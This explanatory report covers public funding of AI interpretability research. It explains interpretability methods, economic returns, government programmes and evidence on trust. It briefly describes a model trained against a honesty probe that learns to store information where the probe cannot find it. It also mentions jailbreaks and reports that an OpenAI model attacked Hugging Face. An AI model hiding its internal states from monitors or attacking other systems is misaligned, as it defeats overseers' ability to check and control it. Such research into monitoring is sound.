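# Public funding of AI interpretability research: its economic and safety returns

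## What interpretability research is and what counts as a return on it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour in terms that people can understand and test, often by studying the model's internals. AI companies, universities and independent groups all take part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and smaller organisations such as Apollo Research. Governments have begun to fund some of this work, and people disagree about whether the money strengthens the national economy, makes AI safer or only pays to repeat what companies already do.

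### Why developers cannot read a trained network

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so if a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, someone can find the faulty line and correct it. To make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers instead write a training procedure that adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings, a little at a time, until the model's output fits the training data. Nobody chooses the individual settings or writes down what they are for. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the field, repeats the common summary that such models are "grown, not built". It puts a modern model at millions of neurons (simple units that combine incoming numbers and pass on a result) and trillions of connections between them.

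A model's developer can print out every number inside it, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. The model turns the words it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers try to decode these activations. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but then they found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, which makes a single neuron hard to interpret by itself.

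Researchers now dispute how tangled the networks are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to propose the superposition account, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in one open language model have one main function, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit behind that number preliminary. He also reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and does not much change the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Even if Cammarata is right, researchers who had labelled every neuron would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce one answer.

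### How researchers look inside

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model answers "Sydney". The network may hold no usable information about Canberra, or its activations may mark "Sydney" as false even though the model outputs it. In the second case, people say that the model "knows" its answer is false. "Knows" here need only mean that the network contains this information but its output doesn't reflect it.

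The two cases look identical on the screen, and asking the model how sure it is may not help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar which found that the uncertainty signal in a model's activations does not show up in the confidence the model states. Telling the cases apart requires looking at the model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for the parts of a network that cause a given behaviour, has several tools for this.

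A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For the Sydney question, researchers would give the model many statements they know to be true or false, record the activations for each, and fit weights that separate the two groups. Given a new activation, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "false" if the total passes a threshold. Astral Codex Ten describes a probe as at best a primitive lie detector. Its accuracy depends on the examples used to train it, so a probe fitted to statements about geography might miss a false claim about medicine.

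A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labelled examples, that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, and then reconstructs the original from that list. Because only a few entries can be active at once, researchers hope that each entry, which they call a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, reported that Anthropic had that year found features for immunology, coding errors and deception in one of its Claude models. A researcher with such a list could check which features are active when the model writes "Sydney". Someone still has to decide what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and first impressions can mislead. A feature that seems to represent "God" might respond to any vaguely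 awe-inspiring passage. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that certain ordinary neurons do as well as these features on sparsity, which weakens one reason for training the second network.

Probes and autoencoders find patterns that accompany a behaviour. Causal intervention tests whether a pattern affects that behaviour by changing an internal part of the model and observing the output. For example, Anthropic added the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to Claude's internal representation of every word, and Lee recounts that the chatbot then worked the bridge into its response to any question. In the Sydney case, a researcher would weaken or strengthen the pattern associated with falsehood and ask the question again. If the answer changes to "Canberra", the pattern probably plays some part in producing the answer. If nothing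 changes, the probe may have found a pattern that accompanies the falsehood without causing it, though the researcher may also have intervened at the wrong place in the network.

Newer tools translate activations into text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in activations and answer plain-English questions about them, so a researcher could ask whether the statement about Sydney is true. This is convenient, but the training needs questions whose answers researchers already know. The oracle also replies in a plain sentence without indicating how certain it is, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* points out.

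Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers by making a round trip. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match: in symbols, it minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original list of numbers and ĥ the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations this way. (Guessing the average every time would score zero.)

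They also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model wrote next. They asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the network. The edit worked about half the time, producing, for example, a line about "a ferocious mouse".

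A description of the Sydney answer might mention Canberra, which would be a good lead but not proof, because the scoring rule doesn't require the text to be true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these tools make false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with training. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and checks them with other methods. The tools also require a lot of computation, since they generate hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation.

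Researchers' goals have also changed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical problems directly. Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a new emphasis on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

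### The older programme of explainable AI

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the older programme of making AI outputs understandable to the people who use them. It does not always examine the model's internals. A bank whose model turns down a loan might tell the applicant that income and missed payments counted most. For the Sydney answer, an XAI tool might highlight the words in the question that most affected the response. This may help the user, but it does not show whether the network contained the information that the answer was false.

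The two programmes overlap, and a good account of a model's internals can help produce a good explanation for users. But either can succeed without the other. An explanation may satisfy a customer without describing the computation that took place, and a correct description of the computation may be useful only to specialists.

### Private and social returns

Suppose a better probe for detecting false answers would cost $10 million to develop. The company that pays for it would earn $6 million from more reliable products. Others would gain $20 million, including rival developers who adopt the method and businesses that lose less money to wrong answers.

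The private return is the gain to whoever paid for the research, here $6 million. The social return is the gain to everyone, including the funder, here $26 million. The $20 million difference is a spillover, a benefit or harm from the research that falls on people other than its funder. Because the project costs $10 million, the company would lose $4 million, while society as a whole would gain $16 million. The company therefore declines the project, and its managers need not be short-sighted to do so.

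Spillovers tend to be large when the result is a public good, which many people can use at once and which is hard to withhold from those who haven't paid. A published method fits this description well. When Anthropic released the code for its natural language autoencoders, any competitor could use it without leaving less for others. A company that keeps a method secret can hold on to more of the gain, but fewer people benefit, so interpretability research is a public good only to the extent that somebody publishes it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists considerable spillovers and high upfront costs as reasons why the AI industry does too little safety research.

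A government can count the gains to everyone, so for it the $10 million project returns $26 million. A national government might want to leave out benefits that go abroad. If $12 million of the spillover went to foreigners, the country would still gain $14 million from the $10 million spent. The government also doesn't have to pay the full amount. A grant of slightly more than $4 million would turn the company's loss into a small profit, and the project would go ahead.

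All of this assumes that nobody would have done the work without the grant. But a larger company with more products to improve could capture $12 million of the same $26 million, so it would spend the $10 million itself. If the government paid instead, the world would get the same probe and the same $26 million in benefits. The grant would produce no public gain and would only move $10 million from taxpayers to the company.

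Additionality is the share of funded work that would not have happened without the public money. Suppose a programme spends $100 million on ten projects like this one. Each project that depended on the grant brings $26 million in new benefits, and the others bring nothing new. If the government treats money spent on the others as wasted, at least four of the ten must be additional for the programme to cover its cost, because three would bring only $78 million.

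A related problem is crowding out, in which public money replaces private money or draws scarce researchers away from other work. Researchers can be drawn away even when the funded project would not have happened without the grant. If hiring for the $10 million probe takes researchers from another project and ends it, and that project would have brought society a net gain of $12 million, the true gain from the grant falls from $16 million to $4 million.

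Additionality probably varies across interpretability research. Companies want some of this research. OpenAI has held talks with the startup Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Yet the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned away from the slower effort to understand networks completely. This suggests that companies are more likely to have done the work anyway when a public grant funds a tool they could use next year than when it funds basic research with no foreseeable product.

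### Economic and safety returns

The gains in the example were all in dollars, but the dispute over public funding concerns two kinds of return. The economic return is the extra output and income that the research makes possible. The safety return is the reduction in expected harm from AI, much of which would fall on people who never bought the product. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the same work would produce both, because people who understand AI systems better can use them in high-stakes settings with more confidence and fewer failures.

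That is plausible for many projects. A method that finds the cause of false answers should make a model more useful and less dangerous. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* expresses hope that understanding models will let developers steer them towards being "more performant, reliable, and aligned". Goodfire says it is developing the technology to steer training itself.

Making models more "performant" can raise the economic return while lowering the safety return. If researchers discover why a network makes mistakes in long calculations, a developer can use the discovery to build a more powerful model. This use of safety research is called a capability spillover. Suppose the $10 million project still brings $26 million in economic benefits but also hastens a dangerous capability, adding $30 million in expected damage. The project then has a net economic benefit of $16 million,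 but society is $14 million worse off once the expected damage is included.

A developer can also spoil a safety tool by using it to improve the product, for example by penalising the model during training whenever the probe reports a false answer. As Astral Codex Ten explains, this can lead the model to store the same information in a different place, where the probe does not find it. The model then looks more honest, and perhaps sells better, but the developer can no longer tell when its answers contradict the information stored inside it.

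The probe can also improve safety while reducing revenue. If it reveals that a profitable model often gives medical answers that the model's own activations represent as false, the company may delay the release for six months, losing sales but sparing patients the bad advice.

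## What governments have paid for so far

Governments have paid for research on explaining AI systems since at least 2017, and most of the publicly recorded money is American. Few budgets list interpretability separately, so the published sums usually cover much other work too.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military, ran the first large programme, Explainable AI, from 2017 to 2021. It paid eleven teams to build AI systems that could explain their decisions and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. Oregon State University's team received $6.5 million over four years. The awards varied in size, but eleven of that size would total about $70 million, which gives a rough idea of the programme's cost.

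The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a person decides which of an AI system's findings deserve attention, such as images it has flagged in a large collection. In autonomy, an operator decides when to rely on a machine that acts by itself. The teams tested their explanations on users, typically by comparing people who saw explanations with people who saw only the system's decisions. They measured how well users understood the system, how much they trusted it and how well they did the task. About 12,700 people took part, most of them online and unsupervised.

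Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, who managed and evaluated the programme, reviewed its results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). They found that users preferred systems that explained themselves. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. The managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. The programme also produced a public collection of software tools.

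A good explanation for users can differ from a good account of the model. In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps and showed people different explanations of its actions. People trusted the robot more after watching a live display of its internal decisions than after reading a text summary. But the explanations that increased trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the model that contributed most to opening the bottle.

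All of DARPA's spending on the programme went to explainable AI in the broad sense, but only some of it went to studying models' internals. The results also can't be used to calculate the kind of return described in the previous section, because DARPA measured users' understanding and performance rather than accidents avoided or money saved.

### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the computer science research in American universities. In 2024 it gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, its clearest investment in interpretability. The project runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers elsewhere read and change a model's activations while it is running. A doctoral student could use it to weaken the pattern associated with falsehood in the "Sydney" example without owning the expensive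 hardware a model of that size needs. Nearly all of this money supports interpretability as defined here, although it pays for equipment and software as well as research.

The share spent on interpretability is much harder to work out for TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave it $20 million in 2023. The institute, led by the University of Maryland, studies how people make sense of AI systems, how the public can take part in designing them, and how governments should oversee them. Its headline budget does not list interpretability separately.

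NSF planned to spend $635.65 million on AI in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request. The chapter divides this sum by department rather than by research topic, with a little over half going to computer science. It lists "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among more than a dozen subjects NSF intends to support. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) instead lists "interpretability, control and robustness". Neither request gives a sum for the subject. If interpretability received 1% of NSF's AI budget for 2025, that would be nearly $10 million, slightly more than the whole grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric. The true share could be several times higher or lower.

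The administration has proposed cutting NSF's budget by about 55%, from the $8.75 billion Congress gave it for 2026 to $3.96 billion for 2027. AI would lose less than most subjects, falling 32% from $965.18 million in 2025 to $655.23 million, roughly its 2024 level. The AI figures can overlap with NSF's spending on other topics, so they are best read as approximate. *Super Intelligence*, NSF's web page on its AI work, lists the current total as over $700 million a year.

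Interpretability researchers could lose funding even if NSF kept every AI programme, because many of them depend on the same general grants and student support as other scientists. NSF estimates that under the request it would make about 2,100 research grants in 2027, down from 5,800 in 2025. The share of proposals it funds would fall from 18% to 7%, and the number of graduate students it supports from about 40,000 to 13,000.

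Congress decides the final amount. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion on April 30, 2026. That is $3 billion more than the request but 20% less than the 2026 budget.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Its item on interpretability assigned DARPA to lead a technology development programme with NSF and the NIST centre that tests advanced AI models, now called CAISSI. The programme was to cover interpretability, control (keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working properly under deliberate attack). The item, which also appears in DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams, did not specify an amount of money.

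In December 2025 Senators Hassan and Banks introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, which would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to run prize competitions in interpretability and adversarial robustness. Unlike grants, which fund work that may fail, prizes pay for results. The Senate referred the bill to its homeland security committee.

DARPA and NSF meanwhile designed AI Forge, the programme the Action Plan had requested. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, who agreed on a list of research challenges. DARPA published the list on June 1, 2026 and asked universities to describe their relevant skills within three weeks. It received nearly 130 responses, with a limit of one per university.

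DARPA and NSF chose the subjects partly because, NSF argues, companies neglect problems that have no immediate commercial use. The first list had fifteen challenges, five for each of the three subjects. DARPA described the interpretability challenges as follows:

- **Causes inside the model.** DARPA wants methods that can show which internal mechanisms caused a decision, and did not merely accompany it, and that can predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Researchers might also use them on models trained on scientific data, to extract ideas that humans have not yet had.
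- **Failures that develop slowly.** An AI system might go wrong only after hundreds of steps, because of something it read near the beginning. DARPA wants tools that find the original cause without access to the model's internals, and that keep records good enough to establish who was responsible.
- **Automated explanations.** Expert analysis of one model at a time is too slow for the number of systems in use. DARPA wants software that writes explanations for different kinds of user and continually checks them, since an automated explanation can be fluent and false.
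- **Agents.** An agent is an AI system that sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its own memory. The problem here is to explain a whole sequence of actions, perhaps by finding behavioural "fingerprints" of common faults.
- **Scientific discovery.** When an AI system produces a proof or hypothesis beyond the expertise of the people checking it, they need some other way to judge whether it is right. DARPA wants methods for doing this, including tests of the automated judges.

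DARPA uses the term "interpretability" more broadly than most researchers in the field would. The work on slow failures assumes nobody can look inside the model, and the work on scientific discovery is mainly about evaluation. A DARPA interpretability grant could therefore go to a team that never examines a model's activations.

### How a university wins an AI Forge award

A forum of government, companies and universities runs the programme. GovSignals, the company that operates the forum's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the nonprofit Riverside Research administers the programme and signs the contracts, while a Governing Council makes the choices. The website lists about a dozen government sponsors besides DARPA, including NSF, the Army, the Navy and US Cyber Command.

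A university first joins the forum. When Riverside Research posts a call, the university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and control can therefore enter only one of them as leader, although its staff may also join teams led elsewhere. The Governing Council selects some abstracts, and those teams present their proposals at a "Pitch Day". The council then picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each winner's university. The work lasts twelve months and ends with a demonstration to the council. New calls should follow about every six months, and losing teams may try again.

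In June, DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), suggested $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" for each project, but the first call capped awards at $1.5 million, including overhead. Computing is funded separately, with no fixed limit, based on each team's estimate of the cloud services and model credits it needs. The average NSF research grant in 2025 was worth $192,400 a year and lasted three years. An AI Forge team could spend almost eight times as much in a year, but it would have to reapply or find other money after twelve months. One-year awards are therefore better suited to teams with a method ready to test than to teams starting on basic theory.

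The licensing terms affect the spillovers discussed in the previous section. Under these terms, teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. A frontier AI company and its foreign competitors could therefore all build a funded method into their products without paying. The forum encourages Apache 2.0, but teams may use a similar licence if the government approves. In the June request, DARPA told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond.

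The programme is stricter about who may do the work. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign nationals can take part, and those on H-1B work visas can be technical leads, but they need approval before the pitch stage. Permanent residents must file the same paperwork. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres can't take part. These rules probably exclude some strong candidates, since many machine learning researchers at American universities come from abroad.

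DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners or published a total budget. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter shared on the forum LessWrong, programme manager Matthew Marge promised a call for abstracts leading to the first Pitch Day. In late August 2026, the GovSignals page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

DARPA expected to make "several" AI Forge awards a year. If that means six, each at the $1.5 million maximum, they would cost $9 million a year, excluding computing costs. If the three subjects shared this equally, interpretability would receive $3 million. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, but even at three times that sum, AI Forge would spend less each year on interpretability than DARPA's Explainable AI programme probably spent on its teams.

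By October 2026 the organisers had revised the challenges for a second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine, in four groups. The interpretability group has two challenges, predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. The problem of checking scientific results that exceed human expertise is now in a new group, AI assurance, which also covers whether people should continue to trust a system as conditions change. Interpretability has gone from a third of the challenges to less than a quarter, partly because the organisers now define it more narrowly, in a way that is closer to its usual meaning.

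### CAISSI, the federal testing centre

CAISSI, the third partner in AI Forge, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

The centre received $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in 2026, including up to $10 million for the centre, Federal Budget IQ reports.

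Several proposals would give the centre more money. For 2027 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million, but part of this would pay for grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify where they are. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would require. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported the amendment.

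Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing in the summer of 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He said it struggles to recruit specialists who could easily earn more at private companies. That same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Obernolte cited the incident to argue that the centre's work was urgent.

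None of these proposals sets aside an amount for interpretability. The centre mostly tests what models can do and writes voluntary standards, neither of which requires explaining why a model behaves as it does. It might use interpretability tools in some tests, and it helps choose the research that AI Forge supports, but neither the centre's $10 million nor Obernolte's $100 million should be counted as interpretability funding.

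### The United Kingdom

The British equivalent, the UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has put its funding at about £66 million a year. That is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, more than eight times what CAISI received for 2026. The institute's own researchers test frontier models and study safeguards, and some have worked on interpretability methods. Its total budget does not show how much it spends on that interpretability work.

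In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers working on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It began with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, as well as access to computing. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Some of the money comes from companies and charities, so not all of the £27 million is public spending.

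The Alignment Project supports about a dozen fields, including interpretability, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Reviewers choose among the proposals they receive, so there is no reason to expect interpretability to receive an equal share, which would be a little over £2 million. A project may also belong to several fields. For example, a team could use probes to check whether a training method has made a model more honest or has only taught it to sound honest.

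Britain's Alignment Project and AI Forge would suit different researchers. AI Forge accepts only American universities and limits who can lead a project, while the Alignment Project has supported teams in several countries. AI Forge projects are meant to produce a demonstration for military and intelligence users within a year. The Alignment Project includes theoretical work that may take much longer to produce a tool, if it ever does. So far, only the Alignment Project has chosen its grantees.

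### Other governments

The European Union has paid for explainable AI through its general research programmes. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists, gave Fosca Giannotti in Italy about €2.5 million for XAI, a project that began in 2019 and developed methods for explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. Many larger European projects treat explanation as one task among several, so adding up the budgets of every project whose description includes the word "explainable" would greatly overstate total spending on explainable AI.

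Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It pays for research through CIFAR, a research organisation, and also supports the British Alignment Project. Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. The centre also works on privacy and other kinds of trustworthy technology. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in 2024, which has concentrated on evaluation and guidance. These institutes cover AI safety in general, and their announced funding includes no separate figure for interpretability.

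The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, runs a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" next-generation AI methods. The plan funds work on the theory of deep learning and on new kinds of model, as well as on explaining existing ones. As with NSF's AI budget, the title doesn't show how much of the money goes to interpretability. Work on a new model could count if it makes the model easier to understand from the start, but not if it only improves performance on unfamiliar data.

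## The argument from national competitiveness

Much of the American case for funding interpretability is based on competition with other countries, especially China. Supporters argue that the research would let Americans use powerful AI sooner in work where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give the country an advantage.

### From understanding to advantage

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, made an early version of the argument in Chapter 7 of its 2021 final report. It warned that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and Congress and the public will withdraw their support. It asked for more federal research on security and robustness, and wanted this research to advance interpretability as well, so that users could better judge whether a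 system was working as intended.

The 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists builds on this warning. It argues that developers cannot explain how their models work, so the people who would answer for the consequences distrust the models, which slows the use of AI in high-stakes work such as defence, medicine and finance. Better understanding would permit that use, and a country that started earlier would have an advantage over its rivals. The memo treats the matter as urgent because AI companies expected to need five to ten years to understand their models reliably, while some forecasters expected AI to match human abilities as early as 2027. Unless interpretability research speeds up, the memo argues, governments would have to either deploy powerful systems that nobody understands or wait and fall behind.

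The memo gives three examples of what engineers could do if they understood models better. They could correct an outdated fact, such as an alliance that has ended, without retraining the whole model, make a model forget a secret it had memorised, and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Engineers can already edit facts and remove memories to some extent, but this tends to make the model worse at other things. The author hopes that knowing how a model stores information would reduce the damage.

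The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds a commercial argument in its 2025 advice to the White House, which is that more of the world will choose American models if they are more reliable than foreign ones. IFP proposed a "grand challenge" for interpretability, as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. Experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, argue in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) that the lack of interpretability hinders AI adoption across the public sector. They estimate that American firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times as much as Chinese firms, but they expect commercial incentives to leave some kinds of research underfunded.

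DARPA has built AI Forge on a similar hypothesis, that "pre-competitive" research, which companies and universities share before anyone has a product to sell, can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. AI Forge has not yet published results that could test this.

### What holds back adoption

NSCAI warned about unreliable or unpredictable systems, but the memo applies that warning to opaque ones. Something opaque can still be reliable: doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. The memo's argument therefore needs evidence that opacity itself deters people, and that they would not hesitate just as much over errors, cost or legal liability.

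The American military has adopted AI very quickly without waiting for anyone to explain how it works. The Defense Department had about 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models. That number rose to 1.5 million by June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026) and to 1.7 million, out of a workforce of about 3 million, by the end of August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, blamed the earlier low use on unclear rules and on staff not knowing where to find the tools.

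But this is mostly office work, such as writing job descriptions and drafting reports to Congress, and an employee can read a draft and correct it. The memo is about uses where people have less chance to catch a mistake. Michael said staff still draw up target lists "independent of AI", although AI can advise on when to strike. Distrust of opaque models might explain some of that caution, but Michael did not give it as a reason.

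The department's leaders see other obstacles. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which uses the department's new name, Secretary Pete Hegseth lists data sharing, security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Supporters of the memo could reply that testing takes so long partly because testers cannot see inside the models, so interpretability would remove one of the obstacles Hegseth lists. But Hegseth has also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and the department has less need for interpretability if it is willing to waive the tests that interpretability would help models pass.

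The evidence from medicine is more favourable to the memo. Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 43 American non-profit health systems in autumn 2024. Immature tools were among the top two barriers for 77% of them, financial concerns for 47% and uncertainty about regulation for 40%. The survey's list of six barriers didn't include opacity, so it can't show how much opacity matters, and some respondents may have counted it as immaturity.

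Every health system in the same survey was at least developing or piloting "ambient notes", software that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft medical record. The software runs on language models, which are very hard to explain, but the doctor was in the room and can correct the draft. Most of the health systems had also deployed AI for reading medical images. Yet only 19% of those working with AI for diagnosis reported a high degree of success, which suggests that performance was a bigger problem than reluctance to try it.

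Doctors who don't use AI give reasons closer to the memo's. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* surveyed 941 academic physicians, and of the only 144 non-adopters, 58% cited an insufficient understanding of AI and 56% distrusted its accuracy. Some of them may have meant their own lack of training, which a short course could fix. HIV clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient as high-risk before they decided whether to act. But the 61 clinicians surveyed in *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care* most often chose colleagues' reluctance to change how they work as a barrier (75%), followed by doubts about whether the tools had been shown to work (67%).

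Banks and insurers are adopting AI despite their worries about its opacity. The Bank for International Settlements warns in *Managing explanations* (2025) that models nobody can explain cause serious difficulties in critical uses. Yet three quarters of 118 British financial firms were already using AI in 2024, and nearly half of those using it said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. In a global survey summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon in *An eye on AI in financial services*, firms ranked poor explainability among their main risks, but poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff were what slowed them down.

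Opacity may delay AI more in banks' risk departments. The Bank of England held discussions with firms in late 2025, and RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that cautious risk teams and traditional model validation methods were slowing deployment. A reviewer who has to explain how a model reaches its results will struggle with a large language model, so better interpretability could help. The discussions also led to calls for new official guidance on testing and outcomes, which would let banks approve a model based on its record without explaining how it works.

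Surveys of business in general disagree. InvestmentNews' *AI hype outpaces reality as adoption, trust and bias gaps persist* reports an estimate that 18.4% of American businesses will use AI to produce goods or services in 2026, up from 3.9% in 2023. The biggest obstacles are cost, a shortage of qualified staff and doubts about the return on investment. The figure that best supports the memo comes from Okoone's *A majority of medium and large businesses are stalling AI projects*, which describes a survey by the software company Gong. Of 2,056 British and American business leaders, 30% named explainability as a concern, second only to privacy and security at 34%. Gong sells AI products, and its choice of questions may have influenced the results.

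Together, the surveys suggest that opacity is a real obstacle in some high-stakes work but seldom the main one, which affects the return on research. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save American hospitals $500 million a year, and a better explanation of how it works would persuade them to adopt it two years earlier. The research would be worth $1 billion. But if the hospitals also lack the money to install the tool, explaining it won't speed up adoption, and the research will return nothing until someone solves the funding problem too.

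### Explanations and justified trust

Where distrust does delay adoption, reducing it helps only if people come to trust systems that are trustworthy. Many organisations may already trust AI too much. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Rising, but Trust Gap Limits Impact* (2025) describes an industry-linked study in which 78% of organisations claimed to trust AI fully, but only 40% had introduced governance, explainability or ethical safeguards that might justify that trust.

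Recent experiments have tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from an AI model, half of which were wrong. The participants, in five equal groups, judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the results, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

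| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. This is slightly harsher than their results support, since both raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. But only the group that saw both sides became noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, some of these differences could be due to chance.

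Other studies report similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that well-written explanations of an energy forecast raised confidence but not accuracy, and that text with no useful content also raised confidence. That study used language models as judges in place of human readers, so it is weaker evidence about people.

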